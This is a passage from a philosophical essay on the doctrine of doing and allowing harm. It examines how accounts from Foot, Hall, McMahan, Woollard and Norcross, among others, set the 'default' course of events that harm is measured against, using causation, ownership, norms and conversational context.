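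Farmers say that hail ruined the harvest because they expect wheat to ripen. But if people left a wheat field alone, it would fill with weeds. The crop's "undisturbed" course already includes ploughing and sowing. It is hard to find anything that would count as leaving an economy alone. If a central bank keeps its interest rate at 4% while inflation rises, the real cost of borrowing falls. To keep that cost the same, the bank would have to raise its rate. Economists can try to predict the effects of either policy, but neither prediction would describe an economy that nothing acts on.

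Maudlin thinks some divisions of the world are better than others. If windows often shattered for no apparent reason, it would be a mistake to treat staying intact as their undisturbed state. But more than one division can be reliable, as he shows with an example from Michael McDermott. Someone catches a cricket ball that is flying toward a brick wall with a window behind it. When asked, nearly everyone says that the catch didn't prevent the ball from hitting the window, since the wall would have stopped it. McDermott then argues that the catcher and the wall together kept the ball from the window, and asks which of them did it. Nearly everyone changes their mind and says that it must have been the catcher, because the wall contributed nothing. If a second, infallible catcher replaces the wall, it seems clear from the start that the first catcher deserves the credit, even though the ball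 still wouldn't have hit the window without the first catch.

Maudlin's explanation is that people can think of the window and the wall together as a "protected window", which a cricket ball doesn't threaten. They can also think of the window by itself, in which case the ball threatens it and the catcher removes the threat. He considers both legitimate.

If someone demolished the wall while the ball was in the air, the choice would affect a judgment about doing and allowing. Someone who thinks of the window as protected would see the demolition as an attack on it, while someone who thinks of the window as having a ball flying toward it would see the demolition as only clearing the way, which Foot would class as enabling. Maudlin accepts that the complete physical situation may not dictate everyday judgments about causes, because we can conceptualize it in different ways.

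### Producing and depending

In *Two Concepts of Causation*, the philosopher Ned Hall argues that the word "cause" covers two relations: dependence, where one event would not have happened without another, and production, where one event helps bring another about. The two usually occur together, but Hall describes a case of dependence without production. Suzy is flying a bomber to its target while Billy escorts her in a fighter. Hundreds of miles away from her, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but the shot doesn't help produce the bombing, because it has no physical effect on Suzy, who knows nothing about it. Hall calls this double prevention, because Billy prevents something that would have prevented the bombing.

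A chain of events that is continuous in space and time connects producers to their effects. Hall also holds that the laws of nature and what a process is like in itself determine whether it produces something. Dependence can vary with what happens elsewhere. If the enemy's base had been about to order him home, he would have been no danger to Suzy, and the bombing would not have depended on Billy's shot, even though the shot would have been exactly the same.

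Hall's distinction between production and dependence seems to match the distinction between doing and allowing. When Bob pushes the boulder, a continuous chain of events runs from his hands to Victor. When Bob doesn't use his car as a barrier, Victor's death depends on Bob's choice, but nothing Bob does produces it. Hall thinks effects can depend on omissions but are never produced by them. With Sassan and Baxter, Victor's death doesn't depend on Sassan's shot, but the shot produces it. Hall isn't proposing a theory of doing and allowing harm, though he remarks that if something awful is bound to happen, it may matter a lot to you whether your behaviour helps to produce it.

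Hall's tentative analysis of production also helps explain why, in the case of Franz and Hans, we should imagine Hans away when we don't imagine away the river in which someone is drowning. Hall begins with simple situations in which, at each earlier time, exactly one smallest set of events was enough to bring about the effect, given the laws. Roughly, those events are the effect's producers, and so are the corresponding events in any process that matches a simple one. If we imagine Hans away, what Franz does to the victim matches what actually happened, so Franz is a producer. If we imagine Franz away, Hans does the torturing, and nothing in the actual world matches that. Hall therefore uses imagined situations to pick out a process that really took place.

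However, production can't be the same thing as doing harm. Production is transitive, so whatever produces a producer of an event also produces the event. Bob's parents therefore helped produce Victor's death by having Bob, and Victor helped produce it by walking to the spot where the boulder hit him. Foot also classed an actor who spoils a performance by staying at home as doing harm, but the actor doesn't produce that harm, because no chain of events runs from the absent actor to the stage.

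Some philosophers doubt that there are two kinds of causation. Michael Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, proposes that there is only one, which we talk about at two levels. If he is right, the comparison with doing and allowing could still hold, provided that we can still tell when an agent's behaviour produced a harm.

### What happens inside a gun

In *Causation by Disconnection* (2000), Jonathan Schaffer argues that some causes have no physical connection to their effects. His point about guns has become important in the debate about doing and allowing. In many guns, a catch holds back a compressed spring. Pulling the trigger moves the catch out of the way, and the spring then drives a hammer that sets off the charge. The shooter's finger only removes a barrier and doesn't push the hammer or the bullet.

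Shooting someone is clearly killing them. But if Sassan's gun works like this, his finger doesn't produce Victor's death in Hall's strict sense, and by Foot's classification he might seem to have enabled the death and so merely allowed it. The same problem arises for ordinary bodily movements. A nerve signal makes a muscle contract by releasing calcium, which shifts a protein that was stopping the muscle's filaments from gripping each other. Bob's push on the boulder therefore also involves removing a barrier.

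Phil Dowe responded to Schaffer by denying that causation involving absences is genuine, calling it quasi-causation instead. This preserves the link between genuine causes and physical connections, but it makes Sassan only a quasi-cause of Victor's death. Sassan is still a murderer, so the line between causes and quasi-causes would not be the morally important one.

Another reply builds on what Rickless says about a case in which an innocent man is standing on a gallows trapdoor with a noose around his neck, and someone pulls the lever. Rickless normally counts removing a barrier as allowing harm, but he holds that here no threatening sequence existed until the lever moved, so the person who pulled it started one. We could say the same about a loaded gun, in which the spring is ready to move but nothing is happening yet.

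This gives us a physical difference between a process that is running and one that is only ready to run, but it is hard to see why that difference should matter so much. Suppose a boulder is rolling toward a wedge that will stop it just above Victor. If Bob pulls the wedge out a moment before the boulder arrives, he removes a barrier to a process already under way. If he pulls it out after the boulder has come to rest against it, he starts a new process. It is hard to believe that Bob lets Victor die in the first case and kills him in the second.

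Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland classify removing a barrier as enabling harm, a category between doing and allowing, because no complete causal process connects the agent's action to the harm. They think people should bear greater costs to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it. If pulling a gun's trigger only releases a catch, this view would make shooting someone easier to justify than stabbing them. It would also distinguish that gun from one that looks and feels the same but has a trigger that pushes the firing pin directly. Yet a court would not need to know how each gun worked to decide which killing was worse.

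Schaffer concludes that any adequate account of causation must refer to absences and to conditions outside the process itself. This is a problem for anyone who wants to do without comparisons, since we know that Sassan's finger fired the gun only because we know what the catch was holding back. Theories that are not based on processes also have trouble here. In *Metaphysics of Causation*, a recent survey, Kistler (2025) finds that none of the main accounts can completely reduce causation to something else, though some distinguish useful kinds of cause.

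Maudlin and Hall both suggest avoiding this problem by describing the gun as a whole. Maudlin says that a gun does not fire if left undisturbed, and that pulling the trigger disturbs it however the parts inside work. Hall makes a similar point about a device that fires only when it receives two signals. Seen from outside, both signals help to produce the firing, but inside the device, one of them only blocks something that would have stopped the other from getting through. Hall thinks that either description can be correct, depending on the context.

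This is the best reply. For guns, the choice of description is easy, because people who use guns think about triggers and shots, not catches. The choice is harder for the diabetic. We could describe the patient and the insulin supply as a single system in which the patient stays alive if nothing disturbs it, and then a nurse who cut off the supply would be doing harm. We could also describe the patient alone, with an illness that the insulin holds back. The chemistry is the same in both descriptions, so we can't use it to choose between them.

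## The default as set by rights and norms

Most people would decide whether a nurse who cuts off a diabetic's insulin does harm by asking whose insulin it was. If the patient bought it and the nurse takes it away, the nurse has harmed the patient. But if another diabetic lent the patient a vial and takes it back after running short, it seems more natural to say that the lender has stopped helping.

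This suggests that the default is the course of events in which people keep what they are entitled to or, more broadly, the course that some norm leads us to expect. Such a default would depend on moral or social facts as well as physical ones, but not on what Bob or an onlooker was thinking.

### The net, the respirator and the payment

Ownership seems to matter most in cases of barrier removal. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* describes several of Jeff McMahan's examples. In one pair, someone jumps from the top of a burning building, and a firefighter puts a self-standing net underneath. In the first version, the jumper's enemy takes the net away while the firefighter's back is turned. In the second, the firefighter moves it to another building to catch two other people. The jumper dies in both, but McMahan thinks the enemy kills the jumper while the firefighter only lets the jumper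 die.

He draws the same contrast between an enemy who sneaks into a hospital to switch off a patient's respirator and a doctor who switches it off with official approval. Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, calls this view of the doctor's conduct the Standard View. Fletcher, in *Prolonging Life*, reached a similar conclusion from the ordinary use of "cause" and "permit". He classed turning off a respirator as an omission, to be judged by the customary standards of the doctor-patient relationship.

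Philosophers usually read Foot's account as implying that all four of these people allow harm. Quinn and Bennett treat barrier removal as doing harm. Samuel Rickless sides with Foot and argues that the enemy's malice distorts our judgment. In his view, even a passer-by who moved the net to save five others would only be allowing the jumper's death.

In a survey, Woollard answers with a pair of cases. In both, a man needs a net to save his wife, Violet, who is trapped at the top of another burning building, and he can take one from under the person who has jumped. Woollard thinks that if the net is his own, he may take it and merely allows the jumper's death, but if it belongs to the jumper, he may not take it, and taking it would be doing harm. Malice can't explain the difference, because he has none in either case.

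Other philosophers give barrier removal a category of its own. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hanser considers this morally equivalent to allowing harm when other things are equal, but worse if the agent takes away resources that belong to someone else. He therefore uses ownership to judge the conduct but not to classify it.

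*Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (Woollard 2019) describes how Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland use people's judgments to support their category of enabling harm. Suppose a cart is rolling toward Bill. Everyone agrees that Sue does harm if she pushed it and allows harm if she fails to block it, whatever she knew or intended. But if she removes a rock that would have stopped the cart, people disagree, and they are more inclined to say she does harm if she knew Bill would be badly hurt and could easily have left the rock alone. Woollard finds the category useful but doubts that it covers the removal of every barrier, and wonders whether people would still disagree if the barrier belonged to the victim.

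### McMahan's three factors

McMahan, in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, set out to identify the "empirical criteria" that govern these judgments. He settled on three factors:

- whether the person who removes the protection also provided it;
- whether the protection sustains itself or needs more from that person;
- whether it is already operating.

Removing a barrier counts as merely allowing harm if the agent provided the barrier and it is either not self-sustaining or not yet operating. Otherwise, removing it counts as doing harm.

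On McMahan's account, the jumper's enemy kills him by removing the net, because the enemy did not provide it. The firefighter who moves the net only allows the jumper to die, because he provided it and it hasn't yet caught anyone. The man who telephones his accountant to cancel a payment to a poor village also allows the villagers to die, because he is withdrawing his own money before it arrives. McMahan also accepts that one person can act on another's behalf, so the verdict is the same if a second firefighter moves the net.

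In another of his examples, an earthquake cracks a pipe at a factory, and a worker seals it before a dangerous amount of poison gets into the water supply. A year later, the worker comes back and removes the seal, and many people die. Although the worker provided the seal, removing it was killing rather than letting die, because the seal was working and needed nothing more from him.

Liu, in *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, objects that these factors are an ad hoc list with no unifying principle. Liu also denies that it matters whether the protection is already operating. Suppose two friends are stuck on a mountain in a storm and one lends the other a fur coat. The temperature then falls so low that whoever lacks the coat will freeze to death, and the owner takes it back. The coat was already protecting the friend and required no further effort from the owner, so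 McMahan's rule seems to imply that the owner killed the friend.

Liu proposes that the factors matter because they help us tell whether the agent unjustly interferes with something already at the victim's disposal. Someone who sets up lasting protection for other people has usually given it to them, as the worker did by sealing the pipe, whereas the owner of the coat only lent it.

McMahan's reply brings him close to the same idea. In his later book *The Ethics of Killing*, he says that aid may fail to be self-sustaining, even when nobody has to do anything to keep it going, if it uses "resources that properly belong to the Provider". This covers the coat and Woollard's bank account, whose interest had been feeding a village for over a year. But proper ownership doesn't look like an empirical criterion.

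### Woollard's sequences of facts

Woollard builds ownership into her account from the start. She keeps Foot's idea of a harmful sequence but treats it as a series of facts, which need not form an unbroken physical process. For example, the fact that a boulder rolled down a hill is part of the sequence, while the fact that no wall stood in the way is only a background condition. An agent does harm if a fact about their behaviour is part of the sequence, and merely allows harm if every relevant fact about their behaviour is a background condition.

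Woollard tells the two apart by asking whether a fact is "substantial", meaning suitable by nature to be part of a sequence. Positive facts, which are facts that something is the case, are substantial, but negative facts usually aren't. Bob's push and the boulder's roll down the slope are both positive facts, so the sequence from Bob to Victor is complete.

A positive fact can fall outside the sequence if it matters only because of a negative one. When Bob drives his own car out of the boulder's path, his driving is a positive fact. But if the boulder had been too big for the car to stop, the car's absence would have made no difference to Victor, and neither would Bob's driving it away. His driving is therefore relevant to Victor's death only through the car's absence, a negative fact that breaks the sequence between his driving and the death.

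If the car is Victor's, its absence no longer breaks the sequence, because Bob has taken away protection that belonged to Victor. Woollard calls the absence "relatively substantial" because it is part of the sequence leading to Victor's death but not of every sequence it affects. If plants later grow where the car stood because it no longer blocks the sun, its absence is only a background condition for their growth. In the 2019 article, Woollard explicitly explains this by the default that other people leave alone the property we are using.

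| What Bob does | What connects him to Victor's death | Woollard's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the boulder | The boulder rolls down the slope | Does harm |
| Doesn't drive his car into the boulder's path | There is no car in the way | Merely allows harm |
| Drives his own car out of the path | Bob's car is no longer in the way | Merely allows harm |
| Drives Victor's car out of the path | Victor's car is no longer in the way | Does harm |

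"Belonging" here is a moral notion and requires less than legal ownership. If Victor had rented or borrowed the car from someone else, it would count as his for as long as he was entitled to use it. An unclaimed object that the victim is obviously using also counts as the victim's, as does something a third party provided for the victim's protection. In Bennett's case of the kicked rock, John therefore allows the crash if the rock he kicks away just happened to be lying in the vehicle's path, but does harm if the driver had put it there as a safeguard.

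Guns call for an amendment because the catch that holds back the spring belongs to the shooter, so releasing it looks like withdrawing the shooter's own barrier. Woollard answers that the catch also helps to create the threat, since there would be no pressure to drive the hammer if the catch had not been holding the spring back. When the shooter releases it, the shooter's own resource therefore does harm. This answer is better than declaring that guns are simple objects, because it explains what the catch contributes. It also fits the view that people are answerable for harm done by their own equipment.

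Blair raises a similar problem about stabbing. A knife in the heart kills by stopping the flow of blood to the brain, so the stabber is connected to the death through an absence. Woollard could reply that the blood was the victim's own. Taking away someone's blood supply is then like taking away their car, except that people have a much stronger claim to their blood.

The account does less to explain why small changes in ownership should matter so much. Suppose Victor was leasing his car from Bob, and the lease ran out a minute before the boulder started to roll. If the car now belongs to Bob, he merely allows Victor's death by driving it away, though he would have done harm if the lease had still been running. Woollard accepts that people who withdraw aid may owe notice to those who have come to rely on it, and Bob might owe Victor at least that. But on this account, failing to give notice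 makes Bob's conduct harder to justify and does not turn it into doing harm.

### When absences are abnormal

Ownership can't explain every absence that seems to be part of a harmful sequence. An actor who stays at home spoils the play, but the audience doesn't own the actor. In a later book, Woollard therefore adds that a negative fact is substantial if it contradicts our normal presuppositions. We presuppose that actors turn up and that rooms contain oxygen, so an actor who stays away does harm, as does someone who sucks the oxygen out of an occupied room.

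Blair objects that what counts as normal can change. In one of Woollard's examples, a woman fed up with car thieves removes the brake cable from her own car, and a thief crashes and dies. Blair imagines a neighbourhood where thefts are common and so many owners remove their brake cables that nobody is surprised. The woman would then seem to allow the death. Likewise, in a war zone where bombs regularly use up the oxygen in the air, someone who suffocated people with such a bomb would only be allowing harm, but a method of killing shouldn't stop being killing because it becomes common.

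A review of *Doing and Allowing Harm* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes the opposite problem. An astronaut called Paul is trapped in a cave on Mars with no oxygen left in his spacesuit. The cave contains a pocket of breathable air that only his enemy Peter knows about. Peter sucks out the oxygen and Paul dies. Nobody presupposes that there is oxygen on Mars, but Peter clearly does harm.

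Woollard can handle the bomb and cave cases by appealing again to what belongs to people. People breathing the air around them are using it, whether or not air is normally there. But this makes normality less useful, because it then matters mainly in cases like the actor's, where other people have made plans that depend on what someone does.

The review also shows that a community's expectations can be a poor guide to what its members owe. Suppose nearly everyone goes to church on Sundays, and everyone expects others to go. If someone who never goes stays at home and harm results, their absence may be a substantial fact, so they may count as having done harm. A rule against doing this sort of harm would force them to change their life to suit their neighbours, and so would intrude on them much as a duty to help would.

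### Nozick's slave

In "Coercion" (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick argues that a threat makes the consequences of an action worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events, while an offer makes them better. A robber who demands your money or your life makes a threat, because you would normally keep your life without paying. A shopkeeper who demands money for bread makes an offer, because you would normally leave without the bread if you didn't pay. "Normal" can mean either usual or required, and Nozick deliberately used "expected" to cover both what people predict and what morality requires.

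What usually happens can differ from what morality requires. Suppose a slave owner beats a slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to the slave's behavior. One day the owner says there will be no beating tomorrow if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer of a day without pain when compared with what usually happens, but a threat of a beating when compared with what morality requires, which is that nobody beats the slave at all.

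Nozick concluded that the slave owner's proposal is a threat. He suggested that when the usual course and the morally required one differ, we should use whichever the recipient prefers as the baseline, and the slave would prefer not to be beaten. In another of his examples, a dealer who regularly sells drugs to an addict announces one day that the addict can have them only by beating someone up. The dealer isn't morally required to supply drugs, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so this is a threat too.

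The rule gives us a comparison for judging whether someone is under pressure. Its answers are plausible, but they don't show that one course of events is the real default. If we wanted to know instead whether the slave had any reason to welcome the announcement, we would compare it with the usual beating.

A purely moral default would also have a problem, which the philosopher G. A. Cohen pointed out in criticising Nozick's later work on freedom. If only violations of our rights can make us less free, then a murderer whom the state justly imprisons is no less free than before. We then can't explain why imprisonment needs a justification by pointing to the prisoner's loss of freedom.

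### The gardener and the neighbour

The same two meanings of "normal" appear in theories of causation. A gardener whose job is to water some plants doesn't water them, and they die. It seems obvious that the gardener's failure caused their death. But the plants would also have lived if a neighbour had watered them. If a cause is anything without which an event would not have happened, the neighbour's failure to water the plants was also a cause, and so was everyone else's.

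The philosopher Sarah McGrath took up this problem in "Causation by Omission" (2005). We seem to have to either deny that omissions are ever causes or count an absurd number of them as causes. McGrath's answer is roughly that an omission causes an outcome only if the missing event would have been a normal way of preventing it. What counts as normal can depend on several kinds of norm, including promises, duties and the functions of organs and machines. The gardener was supposed to water the plants and the neighbour wasn't, so only the gardener's omission is a cause. McGrath accepted that this makes causation partly normative.

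Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe, in "Cause and Norm" (2009), offer an explanation of why we might want a concept of causation that depends on norms. We often look for causes because we want to know what to change. If we want healthy plants, it usually makes more sense to get the gardener to tend them than to recruit the neighbour. So when we imagine how things could have gone differently, we tend to replace something abnormal with something normal, and to pick out the abnormal thing as the cause.

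Joseph Halpern and Hitchcock turned this into a formal theory in "Graded Causation and Defaults" (2015). They start with a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations showing how some depend on others. For the plants, let *G* be 1 if the gardener waters them and 0 if not, let *N* be the same for the neighbour, and let *D* be 1 if the plants die. Then

*D* = (1 − *G*)(1 − *N*)

In fact, *G* and *N* are both 0, so *D* is 1. Changing either *G* or *N* to 1 makes *D* 0, so the equation treats the two people alike.

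Halpern and Hitchcock add a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are. Something counts as a cause only if changing it changes the outcome in some possible situation that is at least as normal as the actual one. The gardener's omission qualifies because it would have been more normal for the gardener to do the watering, but the neighbour's doesn't, because it would have been less normal for the neighbour to do it. Alternatively, we can count both omissions as causes and rank the gardener's higher.

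In "Cause without Default" (2017), Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argue against building defaults into causal models. They think it is unclear what makes something a default, because the idea combines very different standards. If the gardener has neglected the plants for years, watering them would be unusual but still required. A defender of the theory then has to decide whether what is usual or what is required matters more, as Nozick did in the case of the slave.

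They also argue that some examples that seem to require defaults rely on models that leave too much out. In a well-known case, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has decided not to use any poison. The person survives if there is an antidote or no poison, just as a window breaks if one rock or another hits it. When two rocks hit the window together, each seems to be a cause, but the antidote didn't cause the person's survival. Defenders of defaults can explain this difference by saying an absence of poison is normal.

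But we can distinguish the cases without mentioning normality if we add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison. Both rocks strike the window, whereas the antidote never neutralises anything because there is no poison in the coffee. The cases look alike in the simple model because it omits this difference.

An extra variable won't distinguish the gardener from the neighbour, since neither does anything to the plants. Blanchard and Schaffer's better reply is that both omissions are causes, but we have reason to mention only one. Norms influence much of our thinking, not only about causation, by affecting which possibilities come to mind and which causes are worth reporting. We can therefore explain why people blame the gardener without including the gardener's duties in the equation for the plants.

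This seems right about causal models, which are mainly used to predict what would happen if something changed. The plants would survive if the neighbour watered them, just as they would if the gardener did. But this doesn't show that norms are irrelevant to the distinction between doing and allowing. Even if both omissions are causes, we might need norms to decide how each person is related to the harm.

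McGrath's theory would not settle that question by itself either. The gardener's failure may have caused the plants to die, but we would still naturally say that the gardener let them die. If neglecting a duty were enough for doing harm, a parent who starved a baby would be doing harm rather than merely allowing it. Judith Jarvis Thomson accepted something close to this when she proposed that we let a patient die only if we are at liberty to behave as we do. McMahan thinks that people who say such a parent kills the baby are letting their moral condemnation affect their description. So defaults based on ownership and on duty can give different answers about the same neglect.

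### Is the argument circular?

A default based on entitlements risks circularity, as any moral default does. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) presses this objection, suggesting that McMahan classes some withdrawals of aid as letting die because their permissibility unconsciously influences him. It argues that killing can't be a moral concept, because earthquakes and predators kill. There is also a clear sense in which a person who switches off a machine does the same thing whoever owns it. The article proposes that removing life support always causes the death, even when the underlying disease kills the patient. If so, causing death is often permissible, which counts against the doctrine of doing and allowing.

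According to the article, McMahan's view also has odd consequences. McMahan accepts that someone who takes fish he has bred from their aquarium lets them die. But if a fish from the sea has slipped in among them and he takes them all out, he apparently kills that fish and lets the others die. McMahan's view also implies that someone who is providing a patient's life support would let the patient die by removing it. Yet leaving it running also seems to be letting the patient live, and we would normally expect the alternative to letting something happen to be doing something that prevents it.

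McMahan offers a counterexample to the view that any action that leads immediately to a death is killing. Someone grabs you to use your body as a shield against a lethal threat, and you pull free. On that view, you have killed the person who grabbed you. The article replies that you cause the person's death but are entitled to do so. Both sides agree that you may pull free, but they disagree about whether your right to your body affects what you did or only whether you were justified.

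We can, though, use ownership to classify what someone did without first deciding whether it was permissible. Suppose the man who owns the net takes it from under the jumper because he doesn't want the heat to damage its expensive frame. Woollard counts this as allowing harm because the net is his, even though removing it is outrageous and impermissible, and many people would call it murder.

The objection returns when we ask what it means for something to belong to a person. Woollard answers that the person must have at least some say over what happens to it. Other people may not damage or use it without permission, and the owner doesn't have to make it available to them whenever they need it more. But this authority has limits. If a rainstorm soaks you while a bystander holds a spare umbrella, the bystander hasn't infringed your authority over your body.

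Woollard describes these protections as guarding against two kinds of imposition. Bob's behaviour intrudes on Victor's body if Bob pushes the boulder onto him, and Victor's needs would intrude on Bob's body if Bob had to give up his life to stop the boulder. The doctrine of doing and allowing protects people against both by forbidding Bob to push the boulder and permitting him to leave. Woollard concludes that without some version of the doctrine, nothing would really belong to anyone.

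A critic can reply that this builds the doctrine into the word "belong". Perhaps our bodies only "belong*" to us, where belonging* protects us equally against harm that others do and harm that they allow. Woollard answers that such a right would give each of us a claim on other people's bodies. If nobody were permitted to allow harm to Victor's body, Bob would have to use his own body to protect it, and Victor would have to do the same for Bob. Neither would be free to use his body for his own purposes, so belonging* would give people some protection but take away their control over their own bodies.

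This shows what a critic has to give up, but not that the critic is wrong to give it up. So we need a reason to think that our bodies belong to us that doesn't already assume the doctrine. Woollard's book offers three, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The first is to treat the claim as basic. The second is that accepting it benefits people, because they can't commit themselves to long projects unless they can count on the use of their own bodies. The third, which is Woollard's main argument, is that denying the claim is disrespectful, given how closely people identify with their bodies, and would leave them unable to choose and pursue their own ends.

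Liu looks for an independent reason in the value of autonomy. Killing someone involves the loss of a life, the loss of the victim's authority over that life, and an unjust interference with that authority. Letting someone die usually involves only the first two. To show that interference is a separate evil, Liu imagines a neuroscientist who tries to control someone's mind with a device that turns out not to work. The victim loses nothing, but the neuroscientist has still wronged them. This explains why interference might matter in itself, but in cases of barrier removal we need to know what the victim was entitled to before we can call the interference unjust. Liu's argument therefore can't replace an account of entitlement.

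Kamm's account depends less on whether we classify the act as killing or letting die. She holds that when we let someone die, they lose only life they would have had with our help, and that this can also be true when we kill someone. Suppose a machine supplies a dying patient with a drug, and the patient's body adapts to it so thoroughly that stopping the drug would cause a fatal shock. If the person providing the drug stops it, they kill the patient, because the shock is a new cause of death. But the patient loses only life that the drug was providing. Kamm says that such a killing has practically the same moral weight as letting the patient die by ending the aid. Her account can therefore explain why withdrawing aid, even when it is killing, may be easier to justify than other killings.

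Entitlements can therefore set a default without circularity, provided that we can defend them without relying on the doctrine. The arguments about agency and long projects best support entitlements to our own bodies, which is enough to explain why Bob may not push the boulder onto Victor. They do less to explain why Bob may drive his own car, but not Victor's, out of the boulder's path, because someone could lose the exclusive use of a car and still choose and pursue their own ends. People who disagree about who should own the car, the net or the village's money will also disagree about who did harm.

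## The view that every default is a chosen comparison

Disagreements about who should own a net, or whether to imagine Bob absent, asleep or never born, are hard to settle. The philosopher Alastair Norcross thinks we can't settle them because there is no single correct default. On his view, an act harms someone only by comparison with some other course of events, just as a person is tall only by comparison with some standard, such as the usual height of Canadian men or of professional basketball players. We seldom mention the comparison because everyone in the conversation usually takes the same one for granted.

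### Looking for the right alternative

Norcross argued for this view in *Harming In Context* (2005) and again in *Utility, Determinism, and Possibility* (2008). He is a consequentialist, and he starts from a definition consequentialists often use, that an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it.

He thinks comparing people with how they were before the act is inadequate, because someone can be worse off than before and still have benefited, like the patient in Immerman's example whose doctor could only slow the decline.

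But what would have happened without an act depends on what the agent would have done instead. Immerman's Knight, who chokes Phil and would otherwise have dismembered him, comes from Norcross's example of Bobby Knight, an American basketball coach famous for his temper. Norcross's coach stops at choking only because he has been taking anger management classes, so the definition implies that the choking benefits his victim. Eggleston defends a version of the definition against Norcross in *Some Acts Really Harm* (2025), but agrees that this reading of it fails. On this reading, the more malevolent people are, the more of their attacks would count as benefits, because they would otherwise have done something worse.

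We might instead compare the act with the agent's inactivity or absence. In Norcross's counterexample, a woman walks in on a cruel experiment, and the scientist in charge seats her at a desk with 100 buttons, numbered 0 to 99. If she presses none of them, a victim will suffer excruciating agony. Button 99 will reduce the agony slightly, button 98 slightly more, and so on down to button 0, which will spare the victim entirely. All the buttons are equally easy to press, and she presses 99. The victim would have suffered a little more if she had sat still or never come in, so both comparisons imply that she benefited him, but Norcross thinks she clearly harmed him.

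Norcross concludes that the right comparison varies from case to case, and that no general formula identifies it. Suppose that someone makes nine exhausting and dangerous trips into a burning building, rescues one person each time, and leaves a tenth inside. If we always compared an act with the best one available, as the button case might suggest, rescuing nine people would be a bad act.

### Letting the conversation decide

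On his own definition, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been under "the appropriate alternative". Which alternative is appropriate depends partly on the conversation in which people discuss the act.

Suppose Norcross's father writes his first will and leaves him half of the estate. Without a will, Norcross would have inherited everything. If people have been discussing Norcross's plans to invest the whole estate, they may truly say that his father harmed him by writing the will. People who have been discussing what a neglectful son he was may instead compare the will with one that left him nothing, and truly say that it benefited him.

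Norcross compares this apparent contradiction to the way we use the word "here". Someone in Denver can truly say "It is snowing here" while someone in Miami truly denies it. In the same way, "The will harmed him" can express different claims in the two conversations, even though the will and its effects are the same.

But people can't make an alternative appropriate just by talking about it. In another of Norcross's examples, Ben spends over an hour in traffic on his way to help his grandmother, who has fallen. His fellow comic-book fans, who have been imagining him with Spiderman's powers, later tell him that he harmed her by not swinging from building to building. Ben can't do that, so it isn't an appropriate alternative. Norcross also thinks that no one in a conversation would compare an amateur's defeat by a chess champion with a winning sequence of moves that the amateur had no way of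 knowing. And he finds it hard to imagine a conversation in which people would compare pressing button 99 with anything but pressing button 0.

This default differs from Dennett's, which depends on what somebody expected to happen. Even if everyone who knew the woman at the desk had expected her not to press any button, they could still truly say that she harmed the victim.

Norcross concludes that harm has no basic role in ethics. If we list everything the woman could have done and what the victim would have suffered in each case, we know that pressing 99 was almost the worst of her options and that she could have done far better without any sacrifice. On his view, this is all we need to judge her choice, and calling it a harm adds no further moral fact. *Contextualism for consequentialists* (2005) draws the same conclusion about rightness and goodness, which Norcross thinks are no more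 properties of acts themselves than "hereness" is a property of places.

If he is right, this is a problem for the doctrine of doing and allowing, because whether an act does harm would depend partly on who was talking about it.

### Objections to Norcross

Eggleston objects that, on this theory, someone could truly say, "Yesterday I called the act a harming, and what I said was true, but the act was not a harming." This sounds false to Eggleston, like saying, "Yesterday I said it happened in Colorado, and what I said was true, but it did not happen in Colorado." Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, replies that the truth of the report depends on whether the speaker is repeating yesterday's words or yesterday's claim. For example, someone who has travelled since yesterday can say, "I truly uttered the words 'it happened here', but it did not happen here."

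Eggleston also doubts that ordinary speakers could be so wrong about how a common word works. English speakers know that "here" and "I" refer to different things when different people use them, but hardly anyone thinks this about "harm". Norcross offers "polite" and "sacrilegious" as words that many people once applied as if there were a single standard, though most now recognise that the standards vary. These are good examples, but learning that table manners differ abroad usually ends arguments about whose are correct, whereas people who disagree about whether a factory harmed its neighbours go on arguing even after each side has explained its comparison.

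Eggleston then reverses the button case. If Angela presses nothing, Vincent will enjoy extreme pleasure. Button 99 will give him slightly less, and button 0 will give him none. She presses 99. Eggleston thinks that Angela plainly harms Vincent, because she takes away some of the pleasure he would have had. He argues that Norcross's reasoning about the victim would commit us to saying that she benefits him. But Norcross's definition doesn't require this. In both cases one option is best for the other person and requires no sacrifice from the agent, so it is the natural comparison. Compared with that option, pressing 99 harms the victim in the original case and Vincent in this one.

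Eggleston's last variation adds eleven buttons to the original desk. Button 100 causes as much agony as pressing nothing, and buttons 101 to 110 cause even more. He thinks this makes it even clearer that pressing 99 helps the victim, and that a theory would be too unstable if adding worse buttons changed its verdict. Norcross replies that people in practically every conversation would still compare 99 with 0, so the verdict doesn't change. He adds that Eggleston can't accept both inactivity and absence as the default. If the woman had never come in, someone else might have taken her seat and pressed 0. In that case, her pressing 99 harms the victim compared with her absence but benefits him compared with her inactivity.

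The vagueness of "appropriate" is a more serious problem. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, argues that Norcross hasn't adequately specified the context or the alternative. Suppose someone rescues seven of the ten people in the burning building. Two observers agree about the facts and about how much better each further rescue would have been, but one says the rescuer acted well because nobody could reasonably expect more, while the other says the rescuer acted badly because it was reasonable to expect all ten to be rescued. Norcross answers that the two may mean different things, like people who disagree about whether a basketball player is tall because they have different ideas of the minimum height the sport requires.

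This makes the disagreement look shallower than it is. The two observers disagree about how much danger a person must accept for strangers, and they would still disagree if each explained what they meant by "well". Sinnott-Armstrong prefers to say that an act is good only in contrast with the relevant alternatives, a view that Norcross considers very close to his own. The observers could accept either view and still not know how much risk the rescuer had to take.

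In *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, Carlson makes the related argument that the standard definition of harm can't explain why harm matters to prudence and morality, even if we add that harm depends on context or contrast. Norcross can accept this more easily than most philosophers, because he doesn't think harm has any basic importance.

### The confectioner and the doctor

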